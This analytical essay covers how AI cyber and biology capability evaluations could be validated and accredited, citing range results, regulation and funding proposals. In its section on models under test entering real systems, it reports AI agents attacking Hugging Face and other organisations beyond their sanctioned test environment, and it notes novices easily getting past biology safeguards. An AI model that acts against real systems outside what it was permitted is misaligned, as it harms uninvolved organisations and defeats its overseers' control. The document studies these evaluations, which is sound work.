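Ten attempts give a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Even if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The average number of steps completed uses more of the data. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps in April, and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

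AISI pointed out in April that the model's zero on Cooling Tower did not necessarily show weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office computers earlier in the range. The newer version finished the whole range three times in May. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading the records of each run, since agents that all fail at the same obstacle might do far better without it.

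### What the simulated networks leave out

The ranges behind AISI's April result had no active defenders or defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered an alarm. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once given network access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* repeated this caveat and added that the evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular capability threshold.

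Zero Energy was meant to close part of that gap. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed it. The designers planted no route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the designers predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time they used the test.

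The model finished all twelve attempts, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate were below 78%. But agreement between runs can hide a shared error. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a mistake in the range's router that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. All 23 successful runs started from this unintended position, so repeating the test could not have revealed the mistake. AISI found and published the fault and plans separate versions of the test that start outside and inside the network, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The fault also means that AISI's failed prediction was about a harder exercise than the one the models completed.

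Zorz lists other differences between the range and a real company's network. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no security team monitored the range and no human or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off some Windows protections that worked badly in a simulation, and the systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that organisations accumulate.

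Some of these differences make the simulated network easier to attack, and others make it harder. Peter Haigh of the NCSC noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, but he warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). That is reasonable for the simulated network, where a bigger budget or a human guide should only help. The result is not necessarily a floor for attacks on a defended company, because nobody has measured how much a working security team would lower the success rate.

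The range also no longer separates the best models. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, so they now differ only in time and cost. The newer one needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and the older one needed 42.6 hours and $429.

### Models under test that entered real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents were trying to get past a hacking test. OpenAI concluded that such agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments" (quoted in Small, 2026).

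The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of them, Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left a connection open. The models used only basic techniques. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

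These cases are evidence that the range tests are valid, because the models entered organisations where nobody had planted weaknesses for them to find. Before July, a sceptic could have argued that models do well on ranges only because designers plant such weaknesses. The three Anthropic cases also fit AISI's cautious April claim quite well, since they involved weak defences.

The Hugging Face intrusion is more alarming but harder to compare with a range score. "Hardened" is OpenAI's own judgement. The intrusion also involved several hundred agents working for six days, whereas AISI scores a single run with a fixed budget. It may show that the models are more skilled than their range results suggest, or that enough moderately skilled agents will find a way in.

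The three organisations were not selected as a sample. One became a target because a fictional company in the exercise happened to have the same name as a real web address. Anthropic warns that the incidents were not part of a controlled comparison. Four of its six runs affected the same organisation, so the runs are not six independent observations.

Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, ended in a real break-in, but this says very little about how often attacks succeed. The review covered every run in which a model could have reached the internet, and most of those models presumably never tried to attack anything real. Calculating a success rate would require the number of genuine attempts. In another of the incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company. That isn't a success rate of 1 in 9,000 either, because scanning an address isn't an attempt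 to break in. The incident does show that an attacker who will take any victim can succeed even when the chance of breaking into a particular organisation is low.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes a challenge that AISI ran 122 times across several models with access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Because the total number of runs is known, this is a proper proportion. However, it measures how often agents acted, which depends partly on their restraint, while a capability test is meant to establish how often they could succeed.

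The intrusions cannot establish a threshold, such as the range score above which a model becomes dangerous to ordinary companies. That would require testing models with low, middling and high range scores against comparable real targets. Anthropic's three models all got in, so their results don't show where a weaker model would start to fail. Exploiting a weak password may also need little of the skill that a 32-step range tests. For most of each run, the models thought the real systems were part of the exercise, the reverse of a model noticing that it is being tested. One of them stopped when it realised its mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards that customers encounter, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks.

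### Designing a criterion study

People already compare test results with real-world outcomes informally. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. The sceptics are right to check a test against something outside it, but they had not said in advance how many attacks would count, or by when. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that benchmarks exaggerate the danger, that safeguards worked, that criminals were slow to adopt the model, or that victims had not yet noticed.

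In a proper study, the evaluator would first register a prediction before the model's release. The evaluator would specify the type of victim, the record used to count intrusions, the period, and the result that would prove the prediction wrong. For example, the evaluator might predict that within six months insurers will record at least 25% more intrusions at companies without a security team, compared with the trend at companies with one.

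The second group matters because many other things change in six months. Suppose recorded intrusions rise from 200 to 280 at the weakly defended companies and from 50 to 55 at the others (invented figures). Those are rises of 40% and 10%. Since 1.40/1.10 is 1.27, the weakly defended companies would have suffered about 27% more intrusions than the general trend would explain, and the prediction would narrowly pass. The evaluator would then have to show that nothing else, such as a newly discovered flaw in cheap software, had affected only the weakly defended companies.

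Existing records would make it hard to tell whether a new model had increased real attacks. In the year to May 2026, the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That is about 50 a quarter, and chance alone could move a quarter's count by 14 in either direction, so a rise of less than about 28% would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. The NCSC also believes that around three quarters of the incidents had links to state actors. These actors' activity follows politics, and many of them can carry out attacks without a new model.

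Attribution is a larger problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. The Jakarta Post reports that attackers recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But signs of an AI model in an attack don't show whether the attackers would have failed without it. This is the same question of uplift, but real intrusions have no unaided group for comparison.

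Records also miss intrusions that victims don't notice, such as those at the two organisations that Anthropic contacted. Suppose there are 200 intrusions and victims notice half of them, giving 100 records. If AI raises the number to 260 but also makes attackers stealthier, so that victims notice only 35%, the records fall to 91. An evaluator using the records would wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen. Releasing a model may also reduce the true number of intrusions, because defenders use it to find and fix weaknesses.

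A second kind of study avoids most of these problems. Companies already pay specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar test of whether models could find mistakes in AISI's own cloud environment. An evaluator could recruit organisations of different sizes, let models with different range scores attack each of them while the usual security staff are at work, and log every attempt, including the failures. The results would show how range scores relate to real success, including any threshold.

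If a weaker model got into 10% of networks and a stronger one into 20%, the evaluator would need about 200 organisations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or fewer if each organisation was tested with both models. Organisations that volunteered would probably be better defended than average, but the evaluator could partly correct for this by reweighting. The evaluator would also have to keep the models inside the networks whose owners had agreed to the test, and the events of July and August suggest that evaluators should not take that for granted.

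The study would also have to be quick. AISI found that one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models on cyber tests by four to seven months. Once an open-weight model has a capability, attackers can use it without getting past a developer's safeguards or monitoring. A study that took a year would report on a capability that had already spread.

### How biological weapons differ

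None of these studies has a counterpart for biological weapons. Attacks with pathogens are so rare that a registered prediction for the next six months would almost certainly be zero attacks, whether the model was harmless or dangerous. Researchers cannot stage a real attack either. A company can agree to an attack on its own network because it bears most of the damage and can restore its systems afterwards, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone who might catch a disease.

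Cyber tests also require fewer inferences than biology tests to estimate what a novice could do with a model's help. If a model can complete a whole attack on its own, the novice has little to do except start it, whereas in biology the novice still has to do the bench work. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, but what the models do unaided is a rough lower limit on what a person with unrestricted access to them could do, at least on a network like the simulated one.

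This advantage is smaller for more harmful attacks. Intrusions into ordinary companies are common enough to count and mild enough to stage, but attacks that cut off a region's electricity are rare, and no operator would let a researcher try one on a working grid. Cooling Tower is the only one of the three ranges that deals with industrial equipment, and evaluators have no set of real attacks on such equipment to check it against. If they validated ranges against 200 company networks, they could tell a regulator a good deal about data theft and extortion, but they would have to extrapolate from those networks to the power grid, much as the virology evaluator extrapolates from a harmless virus to a dangerous one.

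## What an accreditation certificate could truthfully state

An evaluator who has to extrapolate from a harmless virus to a dangerous one can still hold an honest certificate, as long as the entry on its accreditation schedule claims only what the evidence covers. The virology evaluator could apply for any of three entries:

- The score statement: "Share of the 107 text questions, version 3, that a language model answers correctly under procedure X."
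- The skill statement: "Ability of a language model to troubleshoot virology experiments."
- The ruling-out statement: "Suitable for ruling out that a language model would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons."

| Statement | Evidence an assessor would need | Who could supply it | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Repeat runs, prepared answers with known marks, effects of changing the prompt | The evaluator | Any competent evaluator could produce it now |
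| Score | Results from a second team using the same procedure | Another evaluator or a government institute | Apparently not published |
| Skill | Scores on new questions the model cannot have seen | Virologists, with the developer searching its training data | Feasible, but not on the scale needed |
| Skill | Signs that the score reflects virology and not general ability | Researchers who test many models | Only for general benchmarks, which mostly failed to separate abilities |
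| Skill | An expert analysis of which troubleshooting tasks the questions cover | Virologists | Feasible, but apparently not published |
| Ruling out | Trials that measure the uplift of many separate models | A publicly funded programme | No; the main laboratory trial pooled several models |
| Ruling out | A rule linking scores to uplift, tested on models not used to set it | The same programme | No |
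| Ruling out | Reasons to think that results with harmless organisms carry over to dangerous ones | Biosecurity experts | Only as expert judgement |

### What each statement would take

The score statement needs no new science. The evaluator would only have to decide whether "correctly" means "as the answer key says" or "as virologists would agree". The second meaning would require a new review of the key.

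The narrow wording also reduces the uncertainty. A claim about only these 107 questions doesn't depend on whether another set would have been harder. With the 3-point disagreement between laboratories assumed earlier, the evaluator could report 62%, plus or minus 6. The evaluator could instead make a claim about all questions of the same kind, though this would still not be a claim about skill. If the 107 are effectively a random draw from those questions, the choice of questions adds an uncertainty of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 107), or 4.7 points. The combined uncertainty is then √(3.0² + 4.7²), or 5.6 points, and the interval widens to plus or minus 11.

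For the skill statement, the evaluator would first have to show that the model had not memorised the questions. Suppose virologists write a new, equally difficult set, and the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the model's score from 62% to 52%. That takes about 380 questions in each set, but the original has only 107. The evaluator could get more data by testing several models from the same developer, or ask the developer to search its training data, but both depend on the developer's cooperation.

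Even if the model had memorised nothing, the evaluator would still have to show that the questions cover most of what troubleshooting involves. A text-only test doesn't cover that much, so an assessor would probably ask for a narrower entry, such as "ability to answer written questions about failed virology experiments". The evaluator could justify that entry, and a regulator would learn somewhat more from it than from the score statement.

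The ruling-out statement depends on how much help counts as "meaningful", which a regulator would have to decide because more data cannot settle it. If "meaningful" means doubling a beginner's success rate, the 2025 laboratory trial could not rule out meaningful help even from that year's models, because its interval for a typical task reached 2.62 times the unaided rate. If it means multiplying the rate by five, the trial did rule it out for those models and those beginners. In either case the evidence would come from the trial, and the virology score would add nothing until someone had shown how scores and uplift are related.

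The evaluator might do better with a fourth entry, "suitable for identifying models that need closer examination". The biology evidence supports this narrow use. The entry would have to state that a low score does not justify skipping the examination, because nobody has measured how many dangerous models score low.

### Separating the method from the evaluator

In their November 2026 paper on independent verification organisations, Kalkar and colleagues propose that one set of bodies should prove that a method works and another that an evaluator can use it. Research laboratories, measurement institutes or standards bodies would act as "validation institutions", running the validation studies and publishing the protocols, test materials and findings for others to check. The evaluator would justify its choice of method for the question it has to answer, and the body that designates evaluators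 would judge whether the justification is good enough.

In the virology case, a validation institution would run the trials with beginners and publish the results. Evaluators could all cite the same trials, and each would have to show only that it runs the test the way it was run in the trials. Toxicology has a similar arrangement. It would also remove a disincentive to fund large trials, since an evaluator that paid for one by itself would be giving its competitors free evidence.

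Kalkar and colleagues propose paying for this shared work from a fund that AI companies would have to contribute to. One of its five accounts would cover open grants for reusable methods and proficiency tests, and another would hold a reserve for replication that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

They also want evaluators to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. A standards body would sort evaluation criteria into those that evaluators can already verify and those that still lack a reliable measurement. The virology evaluator's public statement might then read:

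> The model answered 62% of the questions correctly, plus or minus 6 points. No validated method exists for inferring from this score how much the model would help a novice. The result does not show that the model is safe to release.

The warning has to appear wherever the number does. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a public statement with compulsory sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations. A developer could still quote only the first sentence in a press release, so a regulator would need some power over how companies cite results.

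Their paper also treats "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, mainly so that a developer cannot pass by withholding information. An evaluator who reaches this finding should report whether they lacked access or a validated method. A developer can provide access by opening its records, but no developer can produce a validated uplift test on request.

Kalkar and colleagues propose designating evaluators for defined categories of work, so that a body qualified to evaluate AI tutors would not automatically be qualified to assess cyber capabilities. Each finding would apply to one version of a system in stated conditions. The oversight body would inspect a sample of evaluations. An unsupported conclusion, such as an accredited laboratory's claim of "no meaningful uplift" based on a virology score alone, would lead to reanalysis at the evaluator's expense.

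The proposal borrows from finance, medicine and other fields, and nobody has tried it for AI. Most of the bodies it needs do not exist. Kalkar and colleagues think that policy already pays too much attention to catastrophic risk and too little to everyday uses, so they did not write the proposal mainly with weapons in mind. Their division of labour suits everyday uses better. A validation institution can follow pupils who use an AI tutor and see whether they learn more, but for weapons it can only study a proxy task.

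### What current rules ask of methods

California's SB 813 is less strict than summaries make it sound. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says the law's requirements ensure that verification organisations "use credible methodologies", and Kalkar and colleagues quote it as asking for "documented methods". Neither phrase appears in the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces. The law requires applicants to list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, but not to prove that any of these are valid.

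The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation. It must consider existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It is free to ask applicants for evidence that their methods support their claims, so the criteria matter more than the law itself.

The law limits the legal weight of a designation. An early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the other side showed otherwise. Under the enacted version, an audit that follows an identified standard is relevant to such a case but does not settle it. The early version could have given a developer legal protection based on a test that provides little evidence about danger.

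California's companion law covers audits of the internal controls that companies need to comply with state law, so it may not reach a capability test that a developer orders for its own release decision. From 2029, auditors who do the covered work must register and submit their operating procedure. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the procedure to describe the basis for "any claims" about the "accuracy, reliability, or validity" of the auditor's protocols. This is the closest that either law comes to method validation, but an auditor who makes no claims about validity does not have to describe a basis for them. Auditors can also redact trade secrets from the procedure.

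The same law usefully requires audit reports to state their limitations, including material gaps in the evidence. But it also requires auditors to display their registration number on advertisements, while the notice that registration is not a state endorsement goes on the agency's website. Customers will therefore see the number but probably not the notice.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act. The framework has to explain how the developer defines and assesses its capability thresholds. If a developer commits in its framework to run a virology question set and act on any score above 40%, the auditor can confirm that it did so, but the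 act does not require the auditor to check whether a score above 40% indicates dangerous capability.

The act defines catastrophic risk in a way that resembles uplift, but an auditor can check compliance without measuring uplift. The definition covers a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in making a biological weapon, but excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose AI model. Deciding whether that exclusion applies means comparing the model with what people could find without AI. An earlier foundation model does not count as an alternative source, so a developer could not claim the exclusion by arguing that each release adds only a little to the one before.

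The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has more demanding written requirements for test methods. Companies that sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means roughly that results hold outside the test environment, which is much of what the regulator wants to know. But signing is voluntary, and the companies make the case for their own evaluations in reports to the EU's AI Office.

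The US standards agency NIST runs an online Metrology Center that lists metrics and test methods for AI, and it states that inclusion is not "endorsement, validation, or determination of suitability". Anyone can propose an entry in about half an hour, and reviewers discuss it in public. The catalogue labels the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI "Valid & Reliable". The label refers to the quality of an AI system that the benchmark is meant to help assess, but a reader could easily take it for a verdict on the benchmark itself. One listed measure compares people's accuracy on a task with and without an AI system's explanations, which is similar in form to an uplift trial.

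California may settle some of this. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers must accept evaluators embedded in their companies and whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit. In November, an expert panel recommended compulsory testing and licensed auditors. Licensing would raise the question of methods, since the state would have to say what a licensed auditor is competent to conclude.

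Jefferson Public Radio also reports on guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues. They concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. If they are right, most organisations will provide only the score statement when that is enough to meet a rule.

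### Deciding while the evidence is missing

A regulator or developer can act before it has construct evidence. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as highly capable in biology and switched on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber attacks, and it paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet tighter controls.

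In both cases, OpenAI acted on the possibility of danger without claiming to have measured it. Under this approach, the safeguards apply unless someone shows they are unnecessary, so missing evidence no longer counts in favour of release.

A simple calculation shows when precaution makes sense. Let p be the probability that the model, without safeguards, would enable an attack, L the harm from the attack, e the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the cost of the safeguards, including the honest researchers whom the model refuses to help. Safeguards are worth having when

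p × e × L > C

Suppose, using invented figures, that the safeguards cost $20 million, the attack would cost $5 billion, and the safeguards would prevent half the expected harm. They are worth having if p, the probability of the attack, is above 20 / (0.5 × 5,000), or 0.8%. If they would prevent only a tenth of the harm, p has to be above 4%. A regulator can't get p from the virology score, but judging whether p could plausibly be 1% is much easier than finding its exact value.

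The calculation also shows why precaution can disappoint. It depends on safeguards that work, and most beginners in the written-task study got past them easily. The label "not ruled out" is also uninformative once it applies to every new model. Customers and officials may then start to ignore it, and biologists with ordinary questions will keep getting refusals.

A regulator could reduce that problem by stating in advance what evidence would lift the safeguards, such as a trial that rules out uplift above an agreed limit. A developer that loses $20 million a year to safeguards would then have a reason to pay for trials, which it lacks when a low benchmark score is enough to lift the safeguards. It would also benefit if the trials found little uplift, so someone else should run them.

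### Delay and staged obligations

The strongest practical objection is that requiring construct evidence first would stop outside testing for years. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to a timeline cited by Kalkar and colleagues, so about four newer models could appear in the time it takes to run and report a trial like the 2025 one.

Meanwhile, developers would go on testing their own models however they liked, because the requirement would bind only outsiders. Outsiders without fully validated methods have already found important things. METR showed that one model's time horizon depended on how cheating was counted, and the UK's AI Security Institute found and published the flaw in its own hardest simulated network. A ban on unvalidated tests would also be hard to lift, because nobody can validate a test without running it on models.

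Supporters of construct evidence can answer that the requirement should apply to claims, not to testing. Any competent evaluator could run the virology test now and report the score, but it could not state that the model gives novices no meaningful help until someone has produced evidence for that claim.

Kalkar and colleagues propose this kind of staging. At first, the designating body would check only the evaluator's technical and subject expertise and its quality management, which it can already verify. As validated methods appear, designation would require using them. A small consultancy could meet the early requirements with detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations, without a compliance department.

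Staging answers the complaint about delay, but it has two weaknesses. During the early stage, a designation attests only to competence, and readers may take it to mean more, as the history of forensic accreditation suggests. The early stage could also last indefinitely. Evaluators who do well under easy requirements have no reason to press for harder ones, and the FDA's long practice of mostly not enforcing its rules on laboratory-developed tests shows that a lenient arrangement can last. A law could set a date for reviewing each category of work and fund the validation studies, so that the stricter stage does not depend on volunteers to pay for it. California's 2028 deadline would be a natural time to start.

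Disclosure could fail too if every report carried the same sentence about the lack of a validated method and people learned to skip it. A regulator could prevent that by officially treating the capability as not ruled out whenever a report contained the sentence, and requiring the safeguards to stay on.
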